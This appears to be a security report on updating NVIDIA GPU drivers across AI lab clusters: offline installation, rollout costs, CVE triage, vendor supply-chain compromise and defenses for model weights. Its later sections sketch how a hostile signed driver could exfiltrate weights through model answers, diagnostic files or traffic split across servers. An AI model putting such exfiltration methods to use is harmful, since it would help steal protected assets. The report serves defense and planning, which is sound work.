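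Copying an image with Docker's pull, tag and push commands can change its digest, which makes it harder to prove that the internal copy is the one NVIDIA published. Tools such as Skopeo can preserve the digest.

### What the GPU Operator tries to download

The GPU Operator needs internet access by default, according to NVIDIA's guide to air-gapped installation. It downloads container images for itself and the components it manages, and its driver container downloads the operating system packages needed to build kernel modules on the node. These packages include the headers for the node's exact kernel and, on Red Hat systems, the matching version of the GCC compiler.

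To install the Operator offline, the administrator first copies all the images to a local registry and updates their addresses in its settings file, `values.yaml`. The driver image's tag must include the operating system's name, as in `580.82.07-ubuntu20.04`. The administrator then creates a local mirror of the operating system packages and gives the Operator the mirror's address. Missing a single image can leave the installation incomplete, so NVIDIA publishes a list of the images in each release. Until version 26.7.1, that list left out some images needed for one installation method, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

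A lab that uses precompiled driver containers doesn't need the package mirror, because the containers already include modules built for a particular kernel. They also give every node the same compiled files. The lab has to find or build a container for its exact kernel, so it should choose the kernel and driver together.

Some examples in NVIDIA's guide are unsafe to copy. The sample settings for a CentOS 8 mirror use unencrypted HTTP and contain `gpgcheck=0`, which turns off signature checks. An attacker who could change packages on the mirror or in transit could supply a malicious compiler that adds code to the kernel driver. Administrators should set `gpgcheck=1` and use HTTPS, which the guide also explains how to set up. The Ubuntu samples use HTTP too, but Ubuntu's package manager checks signatures by default.

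The sample `values.yaml` for an offline installation is for Operator 1.9.0 and lists toolkit 1.7.2, which lacks every toolkit fix released since September 2024. Elsewhere, the guide's example driver is 580.82.07, which lacks the October 2025 fixes for the flaws Quarkslab found. NVIDIA presumably meant these versions only as illustrations, but an administrator on a disconnected network is especially likely to copy them.

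A cluster that falls far behind needs more than one transfer, because NVIDIA's *Platform Support* allows Operator upgrades only within a major release or to the next one. A cluster on version 24.6, for example, would have to go through 24.9 to reach 25.3, with a separate set of images for each step.

### Testing, stopping the jobs and restarting

The lab should install the update on a few nodes first, including at least one of each server model. Those nodes should run a job that uses all eight GPUs and another that spans several servers, because starting a single calculation isn't enough of a test. They should then repeat any unusual operations that the cluster depends on.

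The September driver release shows why the unusual operations matter. NVIDIA warns in its release notes that updating nodes with H100s from 595.91.07 to 615.71.09 without a restart or GPU reset can prevent later changes to MIG partitions. The GPUs otherwise appear to work, so the update could pass a quick test and the problem might go unnoticed until someone tried to change a partition weeks later.

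When the tests pass, the administrator stops new jobs from starting on the next group of nodes, a step called cordoning in Kubernetes. Running jobs finish or save a checkpoint, a copy of the training state that they can resume from. The driver can't be unloaded while any program is using it, so monitoring agents and Fabric Manager have to stop too. The GPU Operator can do most of this automatically.

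When a large update takes many nodes offline together, NVIDIA's health monitor, NVSentinel, may mistake the planned work for a wave of failures and leave nodes cordoned. NVIDIA's *driver upgrades* tells administrators to turn off NVSentinel's management of those nodes beforehand. They need to turn it back on afterward, or NVSentinel will miss real failures.

The administrator can then reload the kernel modules or restart the node. Reloading is faster, but a restart also installs any waiting kernel update and avoids problems like the one with MIG on the H100. With thousands of nodes, a restart is usually worth the extra minutes because it is simpler.

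Finally, the administrator checks the running driver's version, Fabric Manager's status and the container toolkit's version. A node should rejoin the cluster only after completing a short job on all its GPUs.

### Four ways an update goes wrong

If a node restarts into a new Linux kernel and the internal mirror lacks that kernel's headers, the driver container can't build its modules, which can leave the node without a working GPU. Some administrators avoid this by never updating the kernel, but that leaves the kernel's own flaws unfixed. It's better to test and release the kernel and driver together. Upgrading the cluster software can also cause problems. Red Hat's *Nvidia GPU operator pods not working after Openshift Baremetal Host cluster upgrade* describes a case in which the Operator's pods stopped working after an upgrade from OpenShift 4.17 to 4.18, and installing a newer Operator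 didn't help.

A version mismatch on one server can stop a training job that needs every node. If Fabric Manager doesn't match the driver, CUDA programs on that server may report "system not initialized". DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* lists this mismatch as a frequent cause. Running different driver versions on different servers doesn't necessarily cause an error, since the strictest matching rules apply within each server. But it makes failures harder to explain, and a program may need a function that only some nodes have. GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack are linked across servers, so it's sensible to update the whole rack at once.

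A rollback restores the flaws that the update fixed. If an administrator returns from 580.196.11 to an earlier R580 driver because jobs are crashing, the node becomes vulnerable to CVE-2026-65152 again. The rollback may also fail. In *Issue when upgrading cuda driver to R470*, the owner of an NVIDIA DGX-2 server tried to return to R450 after a failed upgrade, but Fabric Manager did not run because its version, 450.156.00, did not match the driver's, 450.80.02. A lab should test its rollback in advance with matching versions of all the components. After a rollback, the affected nodes should run only trusted jobs until the lab finds a driver that has the security fixes and works.

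The fourth problem is that a driver update can leave an old container toolkit in place. The toolkit comes in its own container image, and NVIDIA delivers many of its fixes through new Operator releases. NVIDIA's notes for one such release list fixes for CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2025-23267. If the internal registry holds only the old image, every new node gets the old flaws. The same happens with machine images that include the toolkit, since a server rebuilt from an old image gets the old toolkit.

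Before version 26.7.0, even a label change could make the Operator remove running jobs from a node, which gave administrators a reason to put off Operator upgrades. The Operator can now restart its driver container without stopping jobs, as long as the driver's configuration hasn't changed. A lab can therefore install a toolkit fix separately and leave the driver update for a later maintenance period.

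### Updating 10,000 nodes

If a lab has 10,000 nodes with eight GPUs each, and updating a node takes it out of service for two hours, updating them all uses up 160,000 GPU-hours however the lab schedules it. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is $480,000.

The lab updates 500 nodes at a time, or 5% of the cluster, and finishes all 20 batches in 40 hours. The other 95% of the cluster keeps working during each batch. If the first batch reveals that the driver is faulty, returning those 500 nodes to the old version takes another 8,000 GPU-hours.

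The lab could instead pause everything at a checkpoint and update all the nodes in two hours. A bad driver would then stop all 80,000 GPUs. Returning to the old version would take another 160,000 GPU-hours, plus 80,000 for every hour engineers spent looking for the cause.

Updating in batches is better for a cluster that runs many small jobs, but it can waste a great deal of GPU time when one training job uses the whole cluster. If the job can't run with fewer nodes, it has to wait the full 40 hours, which wastes 3.2 million GPU-hours. If it can run on 9,500 nodes but needs a 15-minute restart for each batch, the restarts alone use about 380,000 GPU-hours.

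For a single large job, the lab should therefore test the driver on about 50 nodes for several days and then update the rest in one pause. The test nodes can run smaller jobs during the test. If the driver fails, restoring these nodes takes only 800 GPU-hours.

The Operator's settings can make a rollout much slower than planned. NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* describes two limits, `maxParallelUpgrades` for the number of nodes updating together and `maxUnavailable` for the number out of service for any reason, including those already cordoned or broken. With `maxParallelUpgrades` set to 1, updating this cluster would take 20,000 hours, more than two years. If `maxUnavailable` was 5% and 200 nodes were awaiting repair, only 300 could update at a time, and the work would take 66 hours instead of 40.

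Five updates a year would use 800,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.11% of the cluster's annual capacity. That is a weak reason to leave a dangerous flaw unfixed. A stronger reason for caution is that a bad driver could stop an important run or damage its results.

### An air-gapped customer's eleven servers

The administrator who asked on NVIDIA's forum whether an isolated network needed the fix for CVE-2026-24187 was responsible for servers at a financial company. Every update there had to go through an offline transfer and a formal approval process. The company had no NVIDIA support contract, and Dell, which made the servers, had told the administrator to ask NVIDIA.

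The forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* shows no reply. In another thread, about a different flaw, NVIDIA's representative pointed to the official bulletin and said the company doesn't automatically repost bulletins on the forum. A lab should decide in advance who will answer such questions, especially if it bought its servers through another company.

The CVE record answers most of the administrator's questions. GCVE (2026) lists the first fixed versions as 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05.

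| Servers | GPUs in each | Driver | Status for CVE-2026-24187 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DSS8440 | Eight A100s | 580.173.02 | Fixed |
| Three DSS8440s | Eight A100s | 535.261.03 | Vulnerable |
| One R750xa | Four L40S | 535.129.03 | Vulnerable |
| One R750xa | Four L40S | 580.173.02 | Fixed |
| One R760xa | Four H100 NVLs | 575.57.08 | Not listed, probably vulnerable |
| Three R760s | One L4 | 580.65.06 | Vulnerable |
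| One XE9680 | Eight H100s | 580.173.02 | Fixed |

The R760xa is the easiest to miss because a scanner that followed the record exactly would report its driver, 575.57.08, as safe. The record covers branches R535, R580 and R595 and marks any other version as unaffected by default. But the flaw was in branches both older and newer than R575, so R575 almost certainly had it too. Administrators should treat an unlisted, unsupported branch as vulnerable unless NVIDIA says otherwise.

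NVIDIA can't make the update mandatory, though a regulator or a company's own rules might. The CVE record doesn't exempt isolated networks. CISA had recorded no exploitation when the CVE was published, but according to the record, an attacker needs only an ordinary account and no help from another user, and a successful attack could give total control of the affected component. Servers where several people run code should therefore be updated first, as OSG also recommended to its members.

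By December 2026, an update that fixes only the May flaw would not be worth putting through approval. Version 535.309.01 would leave the four R535 servers on an unsupported branch, and version 580.173.02, which was safe in May, predates the December fix. The administrator could move all eleven servers to 580.196.11, which supports every GPU on the list and runs programs built for older versions of CUDA. That would require only one set of tests and one approval. The XE9680 would also need the matching version of Fabric Manager.

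### How long to wait for a sound update

Waiting gives other operators time to find faults in a new driver. NVIDIA's warning about MIG on the H100, for example, would have helped anyone who read it before updating. Operators of restricted clusters have more reason to be cautious than most, because replacing a bad driver may require another transfer and approval.

But operators who stay on an old driver to avoid trouble also keep its faults. According to NVIDIA's notes, version 580.126.16 fixed two. The monitoring tool no longer starts a check of data stored on the GPU board while calculations are running, and internal status updates that had happened every 20 milliseconds now happen once an hour.

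Attackers can also use the waiting time, as they could have with the exploit that Quarkslab published days after NVIDIA's fix. The lab learns little by waiting unless someone there is running the new driver or reading other people's reports.

Labs can avoid some of this delay by testing ordinary driver releases before a security bulletin appears. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* notes that the Windows driver with the May 2026 fixes dated from April 28, three weeks before the bulletin. NVIDIA also released the toolkit fix for CVE-2026-24260 well before it disclosed the flaw. A lab that brings each new release into its network and runs it on a few test nodes may already have a week or more of results when the bulletin arrives. Releases within the lab's current branch are preferable because they usually change less than a new branch does.

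On nodes where untrusted code runs near valuable weights, a day or two of testing is a reasonable compromise for an update that fixes a serious flaw. A 40-hour rollout leaves just over five days of a seven-day deadline for the transfer, approval and tests. If approval alone takes longer than that, the lab needs an emergency process in which named people can approve a driver update the same day. For a training cluster that runs one trusted job, the 45-day limit usually leaves time to test the driver properly and install it at a planned checkpoint.

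## Checking for a malicious or stolen update from the vendor

A few days of testing can show that a new driver is faulty, but probably not that it is hostile. Code written to steal weights could behave normally on a test node and activate only on a large cluster. An attacker could get it into a release by taking over the build system NVIDIA uses to compile the software, stealing a signing key, or bribing or threatening an employee.

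There appear to be no publicly known malicious releases of NVIDIA's official driver, but that is weak reassurance. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights, and many of the national security specialists among them said that most of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

### The Lapsus$ theft of 2022

But outsiders have stolen NVIDIA's signing certificates. On February 23, 2022, Lapsus$ broke into the company's network. Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers’ Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023) describes the group as a loose collective that included teenagers. The attackers probably took the email addresses and passwords of more than 71,000 employees, according to SecurityWeek's *Credentials of 71,000 NVIDIA Employees Leaked Following Cyberattack*. They claimed to have a terabyte of files, including source code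 for GPU drivers. NVIDIA confirmed the loss of passwords and some proprietary information but not the size of the theft, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022).

The files that Lapsus$ published included two code-signing certificates, which let their holder sign Windows software in NVIDIA's name. One had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers because rejecting every driver with an expired certificate would stop many old computers from working. The first malware signed with them appeared a day after the leak, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022).

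Secure Boot normally requires a signature to carry a timestamp, which should have helped. But Microsoft had made an exception for certificates created before July 29, 2015, and the newer of the two was created two days before that date. Microsoft could have blocked both certificates in a Windows update, but Tyson pointed out in *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* that this might also have blocked genuine older NVIDIA drivers. In the meantime, a Microsoft security executive published guidance on using Windows's application control feature to choose which NVIDIA drivers could load.

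In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, NVIDIA said it had hardened its network, hired incident-response specialists and notified the police, but didn't mention signing keys. In April 2022 it replaced the keys that sign its Linux package repositories, citing general security and reliability without connecting the change to the theft. A month later it published the source code of its kernel modules. Lapsus$ had demanded that NVIDIA open-source its drivers, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, but the demand probably wasn't the cause, because the firmware that made publication possible had been shipping since 2021.

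Criminals signed their own malware with NVIDIA's stolen Windows certificates. Linux doesn't use those certificates to check kernel modules, so the theft didn't directly endanger Linux GPU clusters. It should still worry labs, because a group with no known state backing got hold of signing certificates and, by its own account, driver source code. A well-funded intelligence service could do the same without publishing anything.

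### Package signatures

To sign a package, the supplier computes a digest of its contents and signs the digest with a private key. The lab's package manager recomputes the digest and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the package on a mirror, on the jump host or in transit. NVIDIA also signs all the container images in its NGC catalog, and operators can verify those signatures with open-source tools.

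A valid signature is no evidence that an update is safe if the attacker has NVIDIA's private key or controls its build server, in which case NVIDIA will sign the hostile package itself. The *Subvert Trust Controls* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, lists many groups that have signed malware with valid certificates. In the attack on 3CX, which makes business phone software, the hostile program was signed in the name of a different company, Trading Technologies.

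The lab should keep its own copy of NVIDIA's public key and treat an unexpected new key as a possible attack until NVIDIA confirms it through another channel. Many administrators respond to a failed signature check by searching the web for the new key and installing whatever they find, and an attacker without NVIDIA's private key would rely on them doing so.

### Copies from several sources

An attacker who wants one lab's weights might send a modified driver to that lab alone, which lowers the risk that anyone else will notice. To catch this, the lab can download the same release through two routes, such as NVIDIA's website from an ordinary office connection and a Linux distribution's repository, and compare the two copies.

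The comparison has to be between the files inside the packages, because each distributor packages them differently. Distributors can't compile the closed CUDA driver library or the GSP firmware, so those files should normally be identical wherever they come from. Kernel modules may legitimately differ, since a distributor such as Ubuntu compiles its own.

Labs could also compare digests with each other. Even competitors could do this, because a digest reveals almost nothing except which driver version a lab is running. Comparing digests would catch a malicious release sent to only one lab, but it would miss hostile code that NVIDIA's build system added, because every copy would match.

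### Comparing a local build with the shipped modules

A lab can compile the open kernel modules itself and compare the result with NVIDIA's compiled version, looking for code that can't be traced to the published source. This could reveal an attack on the build system, in which an attacker adds hostile code during compilation and leaves the source clean.

In 2024 someone put a backdoor into xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Part of the code that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it.

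Comparing the modules is difficult because even untampered builds of the same source can differ with the compiler version, the file paths on the build machine or the signature appended at the end. NVIDIA's installer also includes a large part that NVIDIA compiled with its own tools, which an outsider may not be able to reproduce byte for byte. In that case, the lab would have to compare the modules function by function and explain each difference. It is uncertain how reliably this would expose a small addition to a driver of several megabytes, so a lab would do well to test the method first on a harmless change of its own.

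Running the local build is simpler than comparing it with NVIDIA's, and it protects the lab better because the lab's kernel modules then don't contain anything added during NVIDIA's compilation. The comparison is still worth making occasionally because it could help protect others who run NVIDIA's build.

Neither method helps if the attacker changed the source. A deliberate mistake in one length check would look like any other bug and be easy to miss among a release's other changes. Labs also can't build the closed libraries and firmware from source.

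### Firmware attestation

The GPU's signed attestation report includes digests of its firmware, which the lab can compare with reference values from NVIDIA. In the attestation documentation for its network devices, NVIDIA calls the files that list such expected measurements reference integrity manifests.

Attestation can catch firmware that someone altered after it left NVIDIA, and old firmware with known flaws. Root access to the host isn't enough to forge the result, because the signing key is inside the GPU.

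But the comparison only shows that the firmware is the version NVIDIA released. If an attacker got hostile firmware into an official release, NVIDIA would publish reference values for it too, and the GPU would pass. Attestation can also miss an attacker who starts with genuine firmware and exploits a flaw in it to load code into its memory after the measurement.

Saving old reference values takes little effort and gives the lab one more check. The values for a release should never change after publication, so if NVIDIA's values for a two-month-old driver differ from the lab's saved copy, either the lab has made a mistake or someone has replaced one of the two sets.

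### Limits on outbound traffic

All the checks so far can fail together if the attacker is inside NVIDIA. A limit on the data leaving the cluster doesn't depend on NVIDIA, and it works because frontier models are big. RAND estimates that their stored weights take up terabytes.

| Maximum outbound speed | Time to send 60 gigabytes (gpt-oss-120b) | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 5 seconds | 80 seconds |
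| 1 gigabit per second | 8 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 hours | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 5.6 days | 93 days |

Hardware outside the servers has to enforce the limit, because a hostile kernel driver can turn off any restriction that the server's own software enforces. That hardware shouldn't run NVIDIA's software either. NVIDIA also makes network cards and switches, so a lab could easily end up with the same supplier for both the driver and the hardware meant to contain it.

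The cap also has to cover the whole cluster. If 1,000 servers hold the same model and each may send 1 megabit per second, a hostile driver could have each server send a different thousandth of the weights, copying out the full terabyte in about two hours.

Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Which view is right probably depends on what the cluster does. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for some 600 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each. That might suit an internal research cluster. A public service writing a million answers at once would need about 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to steal a terabyte in under an hour and a half.

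The biggest gap in a cap on outbound data is that an attacker may not need to send out the weights. If an encrypted copy of the model sits in a less protected storage system, stealing the 32-byte key is enough, and no practical speed limit will keep the key from getting out. Encrypted backups therefore need nearly as much protection as the cluster, and the key should be in the memory of a machine that runs the driver only if that machine needs it. The cap also doesn't prevent sabotage, such as slightly wrong calculations during training.

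### A signed driver with hidden code

Suppose a lab keeps a one-terabyte model on 200 servers in an isolated network, whose only link to the rest of the company is capped in hardware at 1 megabit per second. NVIDIA releases a driver that fixes a serious flaw, and the lab installs it within its seven-day limit. But an attacker inside NVIDIA's build system has added code to the driver that copies the weights out of GPU memory and tries to send them out of the network.

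| Check | Code added to the compiled kernel modules | Code added to the GSP firmware or CUDA library |
|---|---|---|
| Package signature | Passes | Passes |
| Copies from other sources | NVIDIA's copies match; modules compiled by a distributor may not contain the code | Match |
| Local build | Keeps the code out; a comparison could reveal it | No effect |
| Firmware attestation | The GPU's report doesn't cover the modules | Passes for the firmware; doesn't cover the library |
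| Outbound cap | Slows the theft | Slows the theft |

If the malicious code is in the firmware or the CUDA library, the speed of the network link limits how quickly it can steal the model. At the link's full speed, the theft would take 93 days, and researchers would soon report that their own results weren't arriving. If the code used only 5% of the link to avoid attention, the theft would take about five years. The lab would have replaced both the driver and the model many times by then, although an attacker who still controlled the build system could put the code into each new release.

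The attempt to connect could expose the attack sooner. A GPU driver has no reason to open network connections of its own, so one packet from a GPU server to an unapproved address should start an investigation. The lab has to record traffic at a switch or a separate monitoring device, because a malicious driver could hide it from software on its own host. During the usual test on a few nodes, the lab can load worthless weights of realistic size and watch for such packets. The test could miss code written to start connecting only after a certain date.

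A more patient attacker would use traffic that the lab allows. The hidden code could encode pieces of the weights in the model's answers, though someone outside would have to receive and decode them. It could also crash the driver, since administrators often respond to a crash by running NVIDIA's bug-report script and sending the company the resulting file, which has ample room for an encryption key. Staff in a restricted cluster should inspect diagnostic files before releasing them, and ideally produce them on a machine that has never held real weights.

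If the lab finds hostile code in a driver update, going back to the previous driver isn't enough, because the code could have altered other firmware in the servers. The lab should disconnect the affected machines and keep copies of their disks and firmware. It should also warn other labs and CISA directly, because reporting only to NVIDIA could alert the attacker.

Another lab with the same driver and an open 100-gigabit connection would have lost its terabyte in 80 seconds.

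### How far one bad release would spread

When NVIDIA fixes a serious vulnerability, every lab that relies on its software has a reason to install the same release within days. An attacker could therefore target NVIDIA instead of breaking into several well-defended companies.

The SolarWinds attack shows that attackers can reach a vendor's customers through its signed updates. In 2020 they put hostile code into updates of the company's network-management software. About 18,000 customers received it, and roughly nine months passed before a security company noticed. The attackers went further into only about a hundred organizations, which helped them stay hidden. A hostile GPU driver could also be selective by checking how many GPUs were in the cluster before doing anything.

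Such an attack on NVIDIA would probably be difficult, however. Its drivers run on millions of machines, and security companies, academics and Linux distributors all study them. The xz backdoor lasted only about five weeks after its first release, because a Microsoft engineer looked into why remote logins were taking half a second longer. The attacker would also have to assume that discovery by any one customer would expose the operation at all of them. Even after getting code onto a lab's servers, the attacker would still have to get the weights out.

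Attackers can also use stolen passwords and unpatched flaws, which are much easier to come by than control of NVIDIA's build system. Using them doesn't risk losing access that is rare and valuable. RAND's experts varied widely in their answers about how feasible supply chain attacks are, so a precise probability deserves little trust.

The many observers offer less protection for the closed firmware, which few people can examine, and hardly any against code that stays inactive outside a frontier lab. A hostile release is still probably a much smaller risk in any given year than an ordinary flaw. It deserves attention because it could affect several labs at once, and because the best defense, a hard limit on outbound data, also works against thieves who exploit ordinary flaws.

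### What the guidance asks of suppliers

RAND describes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. At level 3, the lab's suppliers should be about as secure as the lab itself. Level 4, meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, requires hardware limits on output and asks that all software meet level 3 of SLSA, a public standard for protecting software builds. At that level of SLSA, a protected build service produces a signed record of how it made each package and from what source. This makes tampering during compilation harder, but the record would look normal if an employee had put hostile code in the source.

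RAND's security level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. At that level, RAND wants a lab to use only software and hardware that it made itself or got from an extremely reliable source. A lab can't write its own GSP firmware, so it would have to decide that NVIDIA is reliable enough. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the labs, has since published a draft of what level 5 would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It calls for labs to assess all suppliers continuously, screen outside developers who work on critical components, and extend the same security requirements to their suppliers' suppliers. Under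 the draft, a lab should commission a custom version of any component that poses an unacceptable risk, and keep the source code, build scripts and tests.

The draft also requires the lab to buy from several suppliers where the market allows it, and to compensate with other protections where it doesn't. The clearest of these is the "Weight Enclave", an isolated network in a single building where only approved code can run and hardware caps the outbound speed. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues describe the cap as the protection that still works when all the others have failed, provided the model is much larger than the data the lab needs to send out.

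The draft gives less protection against a compromised vendor when it comes to firmware. It says accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips) should accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and that labs should test a sample of new ones to confirm that they reject anything else. A malicious update signed by the manufacturer would still be accepted. The draft does warn that someone who can modify the firmware can disable the chip's memory isolation and attestation.

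NIST, the American standards agency, has gone less far. Its July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), warns that accelerators and their firmware and drivers often have too little monitoring. It mentions speed limits at the gateways of high-security sites but leaves detailed guidance on suppliers to a separate project. Its example of a software supply chain attack is well known to AI developers. In December 2022 attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components of a test version of PyTorch.

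RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design for data centers that only run finished models. The design uses data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction, and software that never changes. Fixed software gives an attacker few chances to deliver a hostile update, but it also keeps every flaw discovered after installation, so the design makes sense only where almost nothing can reach the driver. A training cluster can't use this design because researchers and AI agents run new code on it every day.

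NVIDIA's own assurances cover few of the points these standards raise. NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* lists ISO 9001, a quality management standard, and CTPAT, an American customs program for cargo security. It also says the company's "Government Ready" software is designed to meet federal high-security development controls. A customer can't learn from any of these who can sign a driver release. A large lab has enough buying power to ask NVIDIA how many people must approve a signature, whether the signing keys ever leave dedicated hardware, and which SLSA level the driver's build system meets. Its contract should also require NVIDIA to report any break-in to that system within a fixed number of hours, because labs can do little to limit the damage until they know about it.
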